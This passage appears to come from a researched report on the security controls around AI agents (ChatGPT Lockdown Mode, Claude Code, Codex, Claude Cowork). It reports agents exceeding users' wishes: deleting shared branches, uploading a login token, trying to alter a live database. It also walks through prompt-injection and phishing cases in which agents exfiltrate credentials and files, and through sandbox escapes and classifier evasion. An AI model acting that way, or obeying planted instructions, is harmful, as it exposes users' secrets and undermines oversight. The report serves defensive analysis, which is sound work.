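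Check Point found that pop-up windows could escape these limits. In The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), Eli Smadja, the company's head of research, explains that ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups and let them run outside the sandbox. The researchers opened a window indirectly, which the interception missed. The content of that window was free of the preview's restrictions and could get around Lockdown Mode's too. OpenAI could have forbidden pop-ups altogether instead of relying on catching each attempt to open one.

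The most serious case involved ChatGPT Classic, a desktop application. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) reports that a malicious custom GPT could send the whole chat to an attacker while the user was talking to it, without the user clicking anything. In other demonstrations, the researchers displayed a fake ChatGPT update containing malware and signed the user out to show a fake login page.

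iGuRu.gr's *Κενό ασφαλείας στο ChatGPT* (2026) notes that in the desktop application, the user had to click before the malware would download. The researchers demonstrated the silent theft in that application, but the article explains that the basic technique was not limited to it. An attacker could also deliver the code through a shared chat, which a victim could open without a ChatGPT account.

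Check Point's report describes no real attacks. Duggan cautions that it is still unknown whether anyone used the flaw before the fix, or how long it was open.

OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September that it had removed the permissions that let the preview open pop-ups and let those pop-ups leave the sandbox. Check Point retested the technique and found that it no longer worked. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. Removing the permissions should be more reliable than improving the interception, because it doesn't depend on anticipating every way that code might try to open a new window.

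Check Point published the finding on 5 November, seven weeks after the fix. By then, OpenAI's compliance logs no longer covered the period when the flaw could be exploited, so a company looking for signs of an earlier attack would have needed its own copies of the logs.

HTML previews may need more attention. About a week before Check Point published, the security company Parameter Labs described a different flaw in the same component. An attacker could take over someone's account by sending them a link to a shared chat and getting them to click the preview once. In early December, OpenAI's list of features that Lockdown Mode limits still did not mention HTML previews. If the mode does not restrict them separately, its users depend on the preview's own sandbox to stop data from leaking.

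### Who needs Lockdown Mode

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the mode because it cuts off the ways to send data out, using rules that no AI system evaluates. The pop-up bypass shows the limits of this approach, since OpenAI had overlooked a convenience feature that could send data out. But blocking such a route stops that particular attack for everyone, whereas retraining a model usually only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

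The Decoder calls the mode a band-aid because it doesn't fix prompt injection. That is fair, since the model is as easy to fool as before. But for someone worried mainly about data theft, blocking the ways data can leave deals with most of the problem.

Willison also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect data against a sufficiently determined attacker. OpenAI's explanation supports this. The company says it disabled some features entirely in Lockdown Mode because it could not provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety" for them, and those features remain available to people who don't use the mode. Default users still have the link check, confirmation steps and a model trained to resist injections. These make theft harder, but several depend on the model's judgement or the user's attention.

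OpenAI's case for leaving the mode off is mainly that most users are unlikely to be attacked. In February, it said the mode was unnecessary for most users and intended for a small group, such as executives or security teams at prominent organisations. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, said in June that the mode suits people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk, and that for them losing some features is worthwhile. This reasoning makes sense for targeted attacks, because a thief who has to prepare a convincing email for each victim will probably choose valuable ones. Most people would be giving up useful features to guard against an attack they may never face.

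The argument is weaker for attacks that can affect anyone, such as those delivered through a malicious GPT or a popular prompt on a forum. Many ordinary people discuss their illnesses and debts with ChatGPT. Check Point reported no real attacks using either flaw, which is somewhat reassuring, but the leaks were designed to be invisible to users, so victims might not have known to report them.

OpenAI has also become less dismissive of prompt injection. In June, it wrote on its help page that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", as The Decoder reported. By December, it had changed its answer to call prompt injection a known security risk for AI systems that process untrusted content. OpenAI now recommends Lockdown Mode for people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection, which could include ordinary users who upload their tax returns.

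People with personal accounts can leave Lockdown Mode on and turn it off only for chats that need the live web or an agent. This helps only if they keep private documents out of those chats. They may also want to turn off memory, because it can carry private details from one chat to another and Lockdown Mode doesn't change it.

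## Coding agents on a developer's computer: Claude Code and Codex

Lockdown Mode protects ChatGPT users by disabling features, but coding agents can't work with as many features disabled. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and test software, often on the developer's computer. To fix a failing test, for example, an agent has to read the project's code, change it, run the test from the command line, and perhaps download a missing library from the internet.

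An agent with this access can also do a lot of damage. A developer's computer often holds passwords for cloud services and keys for logging in to other machines, and a single command can delete a folder or upload it. An agent can cause this damage even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists internal incidents in which Claude was "overeager", meaning that it was trying to help but went further than the user wanted. Claude deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

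### Why asking permission wore out

Claude Code at first relied on a product-level protection. It could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because most users were developers, who can usually tell what a command will do. Within weeks the company noticed approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them closely. Users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

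A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment, and partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work, but that doesn't explain why fewer of them refused later in a session.

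Many users had also configured their agents not to ask for permission. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Other users wrote standing rules that approved every command beginning with the name of a programming language, such as Python. Such a rule allows almost any action, because a Python script can do nearly anything the user can. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI did the same.

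Experienced Claude Code users approve requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the general direction of the work and step in when it goes wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise one agent on a familiar task, but it becomes harder when the agent writes long, complicated commands or when several agents run at once.

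### Claude Code's sandbox

In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code so that it could run many commands without asking for permission. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, the sandbox uses operating system security features: Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. These deterministic limits apply to each command and every program it starts.

With the sandbox on, commands can read almost every file on the computer but can write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Even within the project, they can't change Claude Code's settings or certain files that other programs run automatically.

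Commands also can't connect directly to the network. They have to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each site's name against an allowlist. The list starts empty, so when a command first needs a new site, Claude Code normally asks the user whether to allow it.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%. Fewer requests may improve security if developers read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic hasn't reported whether they do. The 84% figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented.

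The file and network limits depend on each other. If the sandbox restricted only files, a deceived agent could read a login key and send it to an attacker. With only network limits, the agent could edit a file that later runs outside the sandbox, such as the one that runs whenever the developer opens a command window, and that file could connect to any site. Users can switch off only the file limits, but Anthropic warns that commands could then widen their own access by editing such files. Claude Code ignores this switch in a project's own settings, so a downloaded project can't turn the file limits off.

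The sandbox has several gaps:

- It is off by default, and it doesn't run directly on Windows, where users need a built-in Linux environment called WSL2.
- It covers only commands. Claude's built-in tools for opening files and web pages follow separate permission rules, so a file that is hidden from commands may still be open to the file-reading tool.
- If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless a setting tells it to stop.
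- When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try it again outside. Depending on the settings, the user, a classifier or a standing rule approves the retry. A strict mode disables such retries.

The proxy also doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it checks only the name of a site. Allowing GitHub, where anyone can store code, therefore allows uploads to an attacker's account there. Anthropic says that code inside the sandbox may sometimes be able to disguise which site it is connecting to.

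Developers can reduce the damage by hiding credentials from commands. For some login tokens, Claude Code can give the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token only in requests to approved sites. The command can then log in without holding the token. But Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so a developer has to name each one.

### Auto mode

A sandbox needs upkeep because each new tool or site may need its own exception. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. Since 14 August, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

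Claude can search and read files without going through the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project this way, since developers can review those edits in the project's version history. Most commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, it looks at the same information again and reasons about it before deciding.

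The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the files and pages because they may contain planted instructions. A separate scanner checks the files and pages as they come in and warns the agent about anything that looks like a planted instruction.

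When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier's false refusal rate of 0.4% comes from a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, and its miss rate of 17% from a set of 52 real overeager actions. If a team's agents attempted 1,000 harmless commands and 20 overeager ones, these rates would give the following averages:

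| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmless commands | 4 | 996 |
| 20 overeager commands | 16.6 | 3.4 |

About one in five blocks would be a mistake, which usually requires only a retry. Three or four of the 20 overeager commands would run, compared with all of them if the team had switched off permission checks.

On its own, the quick first pass would miss only one or two of the 20 overeager commands, but it would also block 85 harmless ones. Anthropic therefore accepts about two more misses to avoid 81 mistaken blocks. The estimate of misses is rough, because a sample of 52 is consistent with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%, or two to six of the 20 commands. The number of misses also doesn't measure harm, since deleting a temporary file is much less serious than deleting a customer database.

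In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier may wrongly treat that request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

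People may be worse than auto mode at catching dangerous commands. In the experiment with paid testers, the testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and people who choose auto mode may work on different tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every command.

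The evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 attacks against each of several models. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Claude models running with no permission checks, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier more directly by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

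Willison, who distrusts protections that rely on AI, was unconvinced by auto mode when it launched and wants coding agents to run in a robust sandbox by default. Anthropic agrees that auto mode's classifier belongs "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one". Yet it has made auto mode the default on several plans and left the sandbox off, so subscribers on those plans who keep the default settings get a probabilistic classifier without the deterministic limits of a sandbox.

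### Project settings that ran too early

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let an attacker act before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review, and its settings file contained a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read the settings as it started and ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

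*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) reports that malicious project settings for Claude Code could run commands on a developer's computer and steal API keys, the secret codes that programs use to access Anthropic's models. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* lists three flaws, two of them rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity. The third, rated 5.3, could make Claude Code send the developer's key to an attacker's server before any warning appeared. Check Point, the researchers' employer, points out that an attacker with one stolen key could read, change or delete files that a whole team shares.

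Claude Code ran the hook without calling the model, so better training would not have prevented it. Hooks also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, so the sandbox would not have helped either. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept the trust question before reading or running a project's settings.

Codex had a similar flaw. Check Point Research found that Codex's command-line version started programs named in a project's configuration without asking for approval. OpenAI fixed this in the summer of 2025, according to Techzine.

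Asking users first whether they trust a project restores their choice, but the protection now depends on their answer. A developer who opens unfamiliar projects every day may come to accept this request as automatically as any other.

### The prompt an employee pasted in

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher phished a colleague in an authorised internal exercise. The email looked like an ordinary request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt resembled routine set-up instructions, but one step told Claude to read the colleague's credentials for Amazon's cloud service and send them to an outside server. The colleague ran it. In 25 runs of the prompt, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

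Anthropic's model-level defences compare what an agent does with what the user wants. If a web page tells Claude to send out a password while the user wants a test fixed, the model or a classifier may detect the conflict. Here the instruction was in the user's own message, so sending the credentials looked like part of the task and there was no conflict to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have sent them too.

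Auto mode launched the following month, and its classifier would have had the same difficulty because it treats the user's messages as evidence of consent. Anthropic has since instructed the classifier never to approve sending secrets outside, even if the user asks. As written, that rule covers this attack, but the classifier still has to recognise what the command does.

Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would reliably have stopped the theft. An egress control could have blocked the transfer, and a file limit could have kept Claude from reading the credentials. Claude Code's sandbox can do both, but by default it lets commands read credential files. The default settings would have stopped the connection to an unfamiliar server, but in the ordinary manual mode Claude Code would then have asked the employee, who had already trusted the email, to approve it. A strict allowlist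 would have refused the connection without asking.

Anthropic's staff later shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's chat service, to discuss it. Someone then noticed that some internal agents read Slack, so the thread could have become a prompt injection. The staff added a marker to the thread that would reveal whether any agent had picked up the prompt.

### How Codex limits its agent

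Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox mode, which determines what commands can do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask. The three sandbox modes are:

- `read-only`, in which Codex can inspect files but needs approval to change them.
- `workspace-write`, in which it can also edit files and run commands within the project's folder and temporary folders.
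- `danger-full-access`, which removes the sandbox.

Under the usual approval policy, Codex asks the user for approval before going beyond the sandbox. A stricter policy also makes it ask before running any command that isn't on a list of safe, read-only operations. Another policy turns off approval requests, but the sandbox still applies unless the user has removed that too. For instance, an automated code check can run in read-only mode without asking for approval.

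For projects under version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files, Codex recommends `workspace-write` and asking the user before going beyond the sandbox's limits. It recommends `read-only` for other folders. Like Claude Code, it uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and it also has a sandbox for Windows.

Commands have no network access by default, and OpenAI labels the option to allow it "Elevated Risk". Once a developer turns it on, access is unrestricted unless they also turn on a separate proxy. The proxy blocks every outside site until the developer allows some, and a rule that blocks a site always overrides one that allows it. A developer who lists permitted sites but forgets to turn on the proxy could easily believe, wrongly, that the list is protecting them.

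Codex's web search works separately and by default searches a stored index that OpenAI maintains, much as ChatGPT does in Lockdown Mode. This reduces exposure to instructions planted on live pages.

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that combines file and network rules in one named profile. A profile might let Codex edit a project and connect to two sites, but not read the files where developers often keep passwords. If the computer can't enforce the chosen rules, Codex refuses to run the command.

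Codex can also work in containers on OpenAI's servers. During set-up, the container has internet access and can use secrets such as passwords to install what the project needs. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, so an attacker who deceives the agent can't steal them from the container. By default, OpenAI also cuts off internet access before the agent starts.

Customers can restore internet access for these cloud tasks and limit it by site and by method, which specifies whether a web request fetches or submits something. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an example in which a planted bug report leads Codex to run a script that submits part of a project's history to an outside server. A customer could prevent this by allowing only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods for fetching a page or information about it.

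A fetch request can still carry stolen data in its address, as ShadowLeak did, so it also matters which sites the agent can reach. OpenAI offers a list of about 70 sites that programmers often need, including GitHub. If a customer uses the list and blocks submissions, a deceived agent can't simply upload files to an attacker's GitHub account. It could still hide data in an address, but the data would reach only the approved sites. This helps as long as the attacker can't see the requests those sites receive.

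### Auto-review, OpenAI's version of an automatic approver

Like auto mode, Codex's Auto-review has an AI decide many requests that would otherwise go to the user. The main difference is that Auto-review checks only actions that already need approval, mostly those that would reach outside the sandbox, whereas Claude Code's classifier can review commands even when no sandbox is running.

Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical set of 10,000 Codex actions within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and Auto-review examined the other 720, all of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

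In tests on artificial examples, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions. Auto mode caught 83%, but Anthropic tested it on real incidents, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. In the Trajectory Labs tests, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against a GPT-5.6 model with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when the same model had full access. Auto-review seems to have stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but a meaningful number still got through. Shortly before Anthropic published these results, OpenAI released a new version, which may perform differently.

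Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review is not a security guarantee. Testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It may also approve a risky action because the user explicitly requested it, so a pasted prompt like the one in Anthropic's exercise could weaken it too. It does not review what happens inside the sandbox, where a deceived agent can still delete or damage the project's files.

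### What an administrator can enforce

In a company, one careless developer's settings can expose everyone's code. Both products therefore let administrators impose rules that developers can't override.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains that a Codex administrator can restrict the available sandbox modes and approval policies, require Auto-review, set network rules, make certain files unreadable, and forbid particular commands. The administrator can also limit MCP servers, the programs that connect an agent to outside tools and data, to an approved list.

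OpenAI applies these controls to its own staff (OpenAI, 2026). It doesn't let them run Codex without the sandbox, and it limits web search to the stored index. Codex can connect to a few expected sites without approval but needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and it can't connect to Pastebin, a site for sharing text publicly. OpenAI also collects logs of prompts, approvals and blocked connections. When security software reports something unusual, an AI system uses the logs to work out what the user had asked for, and the security team reviews its analysis.

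Claude Code's managed settings provide many of the same controls. An administrator can require the sandbox, prevent Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable, stop Claude from retrying failed commands outside it, and turn off auto mode.

Administrators need to take more care with settings that are lists, because Claude Code normally combines their entries with the developer's. A developer can add to the list of approved sites unless the administrator locks it. The list of commands that run outside the sandbox has no such lock, so developers can still add exceptions in their personal settings. A downloaded project can't add exceptions once the administrator has disabled retries outside the sandbox.

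| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off by default | On by default |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | New sites need approval | Off by default |
| If the sandbox can't work | Runs commands without it, unless a setting forbids this | Refuses the command when using the newer profiles |
| Automatic approver | Default on several plans | Optional |
| What the automatic approver checks | Most commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Actions that already need approval |

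Codex has safer defaults than Claude Code, but its central controls can also fail. When a company sets its rules through OpenAI's cloud service, Codex downloads them and keeps a temporary copy. If Codex has no valid copy and can't reach the service, it starts without those rules. A company that needs the rules to apply even then can also install them on each computer, as OpenAI does for its own staff.

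## Claude on the web and on the office desktop: containers and virtual machines

Claude Code relies on developers to judge the commands it asks to run. In January 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office work such as research, analysis and writing documents. Its typical user has never learned to read commands. Anthropic gives the example of `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in ".tmp" in a folder and its subfolders. An accountant asked to approve this command can only guess whether it would delete anything important.

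Anthropic's rule is that isolation should be stronger when users are less able to supervise the agent. If approving an exception takes expertise that the typical user lacks, the boundary should be absolute and always on. Office workers therefore got a stronger boundary than developers, even though their work looks less dangerous. A developer's agent needs the programs and files on the developer's computer, so sealing it off would make it much less useful. Anthropic considers it a failure to create too much friction for experts or to place too much trust in everyone else.

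The rule is sensible, but it is based mainly on expertise. People who can understand commands may still stop reading them, as happened with approval fatigue among Claude Code users, so developers may also need a boundary that doesn't depend on their attention.

### The temporary container behind claude.ai

On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, Claude can run commands and write programs to analyse data or create files in a container on Anthropic's servers. A container is a lightweight sandbox that normally shares the kernel of the computer it runs on, so a flaw in that kernel can let code escape the container. Anthropic uses gVisor, an open-source system that puts a substitute kernel between the container and the server's own kernel.

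Each session gets its own files, which disappear when it ends. A runaway command can ruin the container's contents, but it can't reach the user's computer because it runs on a different machine. Anthropic therefore focused mainly on protecting its own servers and protecting customers from one another. To prepare for launch, it mostly did conventional security work, such as configuring networks and making internal services authenticate to each other.

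This safety limits what Claude can do. Claude has no lasting workspace and can't open files on the user's computer, so the user has to upload any files it needs.

### Cowork's virtual machine

Uploading is impractical for someone who wants Claude to sort a folder of 400 invoices. Anthropic designed Cowork to work directly on a folder the user chooses, and put the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the real one (the host). The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, file system and list of running programs. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates it from the host. Anthropic uses the hypervisors that Apple and Microsoft supply with their operating systems. New Cowork sessions run on Anthropic's servers by default, but existing desktop deployments can still use the virtual machine.

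The user's folder is mounted in the machine, so it appears there as if it were local, and any change affects the real files. Cowork has three access modes for mounted folders: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. The last mode stops the agent from deleting files, but the agent can still ruin a file's contents by editing it.

Anthropic warns other developers that symbolic links can give an agent access to files outside the approved folders. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location, so a link inside an approved folder can lead to a private one elsewhere. To prevent this, the software has to follow the link before it checks whether the location is approved.

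The user's login credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords. The virtual machine receives only a token for the current session, with narrower permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login. A deceived agent in the virtual machine therefore can't steal the credentials in the keychain, but it could still read a password that the user had typed into a spreadsheet in the mounted folder.

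The virtual machine limits what commands can do, so Cowork doesn't need to ask before running each one. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, which describes the edition for US government agencies, gives the virtual machine as the reason commands run without an approval request. This suits people who couldn't judge the request anyway, but it also means nobody looks at a harmful command before it runs.

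### What Anthropic moved out of the machine

Cowork's whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, including the agent loop, the program that sends the conversation to the model, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result and repeats. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox controls which commands run inside it, so a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can get a command run outside the sandbox. Cowork's original design had no such program, so nothing could exempt a command from the virtual machine.

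Running the loop inside the virtual machine also made Cowork fragile, because it stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host so that Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault. The company says this had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still enforces file and network limits on the code the agent runs.

That argument holds up well for code. Programs and commands are the most open-ended things an agent produces, and Cowork doesn't run them on the host even when the virtual machine is down. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that commands then return a message that the workspace is unavailable, while Claude's file and web tools keep working.

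But those file and web tools now run on the host too. The desktop app's permission system, rather than the virtual machine, now keeps them within the connected folders and the organisation's network rules. A bug in that system could expose files that were never in the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Configuration reference*, for companies that get Claude's models through a provider of their choice, lists an option to run the tools inside the machine and describes it as "Stronger isolation; slower file access and no host-process tools". Anthropic thus acknowledges that the original arrangement was safer. But the option is off by default and deprecated, so companies that would accept slower file access for the added safety can't count on keeping it.

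Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the programs that connect Claude to tools on the user's computer, out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were harder to audit and broke when the virtual machine was updated. Some could not work there at all because they had to reach other programs on the host, such as databases. They now run with the user's access. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow.

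That is a reasonable way to keep out malicious servers, but it does less to stop a deceived model from misusing a trustworthy one. If a server can delete records from a customer database, planted text might lead Claude to delete them, and the virtual machine would not be involved. The impact on security is therefore small for someone who only has Claude sort files, and larger for someone who has connected several local tools.

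### The leak through an approved domain

In October 2025, before Cowork existed, Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found a way to steal data from claude.ai's container. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that a malicious document could make Claude collect a user's data, including past conversations stored in its memory feature, and upload it to an attacker's Anthropic account. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes.

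Anthropic closed Rehberger's report, calling the problem a model safety issue and not a security vulnerability. After he published his findings, the company told him that such leaks were in scope after all. Anthropic had at first attributed the problem to the model's training, which did provide some protection. Claude began refusing the attack after it first succeeded, but the attack worked again when Rehberger disguised the request better.

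Cowork had the same weakness when it launched. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days later by the security company PromptArmor, describes a user who connects a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a file found online. The file appears to contain helpful instructions for analysing property, but it also contains a hidden prompt injection. When the user asks for an analysis, Claude uploads a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of social security numbers to the attacker's account. The attacker can then ask Claude questions about the document.

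PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, also leaked customer records in a different scenario. Cowork never prompted the user for approval.

The virtual machine worked as designed, since Claude read only files that the user had shared. The network filter also followed its rule. Cowork can't function without contacting Anthropic's service at `api.anthropic.com`, so that address was on the allowlist. The filter let the upload through because it checked only the destination address, not whose account would receive the file.

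Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. It now recommends treating each entry as permission to use every function the agent can reach at that address. Approving `api.anthropic.com` so that Claude could run also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. As with GitHub on a developer's allowlist, an administrator considering a site needs to ask what an attacker could do there, which is harder to answer than whether the company that runs it is honest.

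Removing the address would have broken Cowork, so Anthropic added a second proxy that looks inside requests to its service. The proxy admits only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine. An upload with the attacker's key now fails, even though it goes to the same address. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere on the agent's behalf.

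The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers could not have done the same check. The attacker's key is valid, and the servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's software. Only the virtual machine has the information that the request came from someone else's session. The fix is deterministic and doesn't require Claude to recognise the trick, but it covers only Anthropic's own service.

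### Comparing the three designs

Anthropic's own comparison of the designs comes down to this:

| | claude.ai's container | Claude Code's sandbox | Cowork's virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of isolation | Starting a container | Little delay | Starting a whole virtual machine |
| Reliance on the user | None | User must understand commands | None |
| Worst-case damage | The container on Anthropic's servers | The project's folder | The mounted folders |

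The bottom row is more accurate for damage than for theft. Claude Code's sandbox restricts what commands can change far more than what they can read. Discarding the container on claude.ai removes any damage inside it, but does not retrieve the conversations that Rehberger extracted.

"None" also understates what Cowork requires of users. They choose which folders to mount, which connectors to add and which documents to trust. At launch, Anthropic also advised them to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Willison objected, in a comment that PromptArmor quotes, that it was unfair to ask this of people who don't program, and he was right by Anthropic's own rule.

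### Standard parts and custom parts

Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux feature that limits the requests a program can make to the kernel) were dependable in all its products, but that its own work around these standard components had flaws, and its custom allowlist proxy failed. It says the standard components were more reliable because skilled attackers have been testing them since long before AI agents existed, and it advises other companies to be wary of anything they build themselves.

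Two reports from July 2026 test this conclusion. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes how the security company Armadin gained full control inside Cowork's virtual machine on Windows and switched off its network filter. The weakness was in a service Anthropic wrote to manage the virtual machine, which fits the pattern. Anthropic doesn't count it as a vulnerability, because an attacker must already be able to run code on the victim's computer. This requirement makes the weakness much less serious than a leak that needs only a malicious document.

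The second report is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI got an agent out of the virtual machine on a Mac and reached login keys and cloud credentials far outside the connected folder. They combined a flaw in the Linux kernel, a standard component, with Anthropic's decision to share the host's whole file system with the virtual machine and let only the machine's most privileged user see it. The shared file system gave them a path to the host, so they did not need to break the hypervisor.

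In the worst case, an attack on an affected Mac could therefore reach everything its user could open. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users were exposed. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, though the next version of Cowork ran sessions in the cloud by default.

Willison often complains that sandboxes are too poorly documented for anyone to know how far to trust them, and he praised Anthropic's account in May as an exception. According to that account, the only parts of the host visible from the first version of the virtual machine were the workspace and Claude's settings folder. Good documentation helps outsiders judge a design, but only an attack showed how much the boundary depended on the Linux kernel inside the machine.

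### Moving Cowork to the cloud

Since 6 October 2026, all new Cowork tasks on personal plans run on Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Users can't opt out, though they can finish tasks they had already started on their computers. The main advantage is that a task continues after the user closes the laptop.

The design resembles claude.ai's container. Each session gets a sandbox, which Anthropic destroys afterwards. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, so code that takes control of the sandbox can't reconfigure the proxy. Tokens for connectors never enter the sandbox, because Anthropic's servers make the calls to connectors.

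Claude can still reach folders on the user's computer, but only those the user has connected and only while the desktop app is open. The app checks each request against the user's permissions. When a task needs a file in the cloud, Claude fetches a copy of only that file. This setup protects the rest of the computer from an escape like the one on the Mac, since escaped code would end up on Anthropic's servers. As a result, it matters more that Anthropic keeps its customers separated from one another.

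Anthropic suggests Claude Code in the desktop app for people who want new tasks to run only on their own computer. This conflicts with its rule about supervision, because an office worker who follows the advice for privacy gives up the virtual machine and uses a product designed for people who can read commands.

### What companies can restrict and what they can see

Companies can limit which folders employees connect to Cowork, usually through device management software, which configures employees' computers centrally. By default, employees can connect any folder. Once an administrator lists the permitted folders, the app refuses all others. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* confirms that the app follows symbolic links before checking a folder against the list. An empty list blocks all local folders.

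The list controls which folders people can connect, but it doesn't restrict access to individual files within them. If an administrator permits the Documents folder and the payroll is in it, Claude can read the payroll. Administrators can make a folder read-only, which protects its files from damage, but they can still be stolen. Anthropic advises keeping sensitive data outside the permitted folders.

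Administrators can also disable local MCP servers and restrict network access. Enterprise customers' cloud sessions have no network access by default. In the edition for companies with their own model provider, the network allowlist covers commands, software installation and page fetches. It doesn't cover web search or traffic to MCP servers, so a company that blocks every outside website could still lose data through a connected service.

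The virtual machine also makes Claude's activity harder for security teams to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. This software can detect that a virtual machine is running but not what happens inside it, because the isolation that contains Claude also blocks the software. Cloud sessions don't solve the problem, since they run on computers where the company has no EDR software.

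Anthropic offers event exports as a partial substitute, described in *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. A company can stream these records into its own monitoring software. They show each tool Claude used, whether it succeeded, and whether the user approved it or existing permissions allowed it. An identifier links everything that followed from one request, which should make investigations easier.

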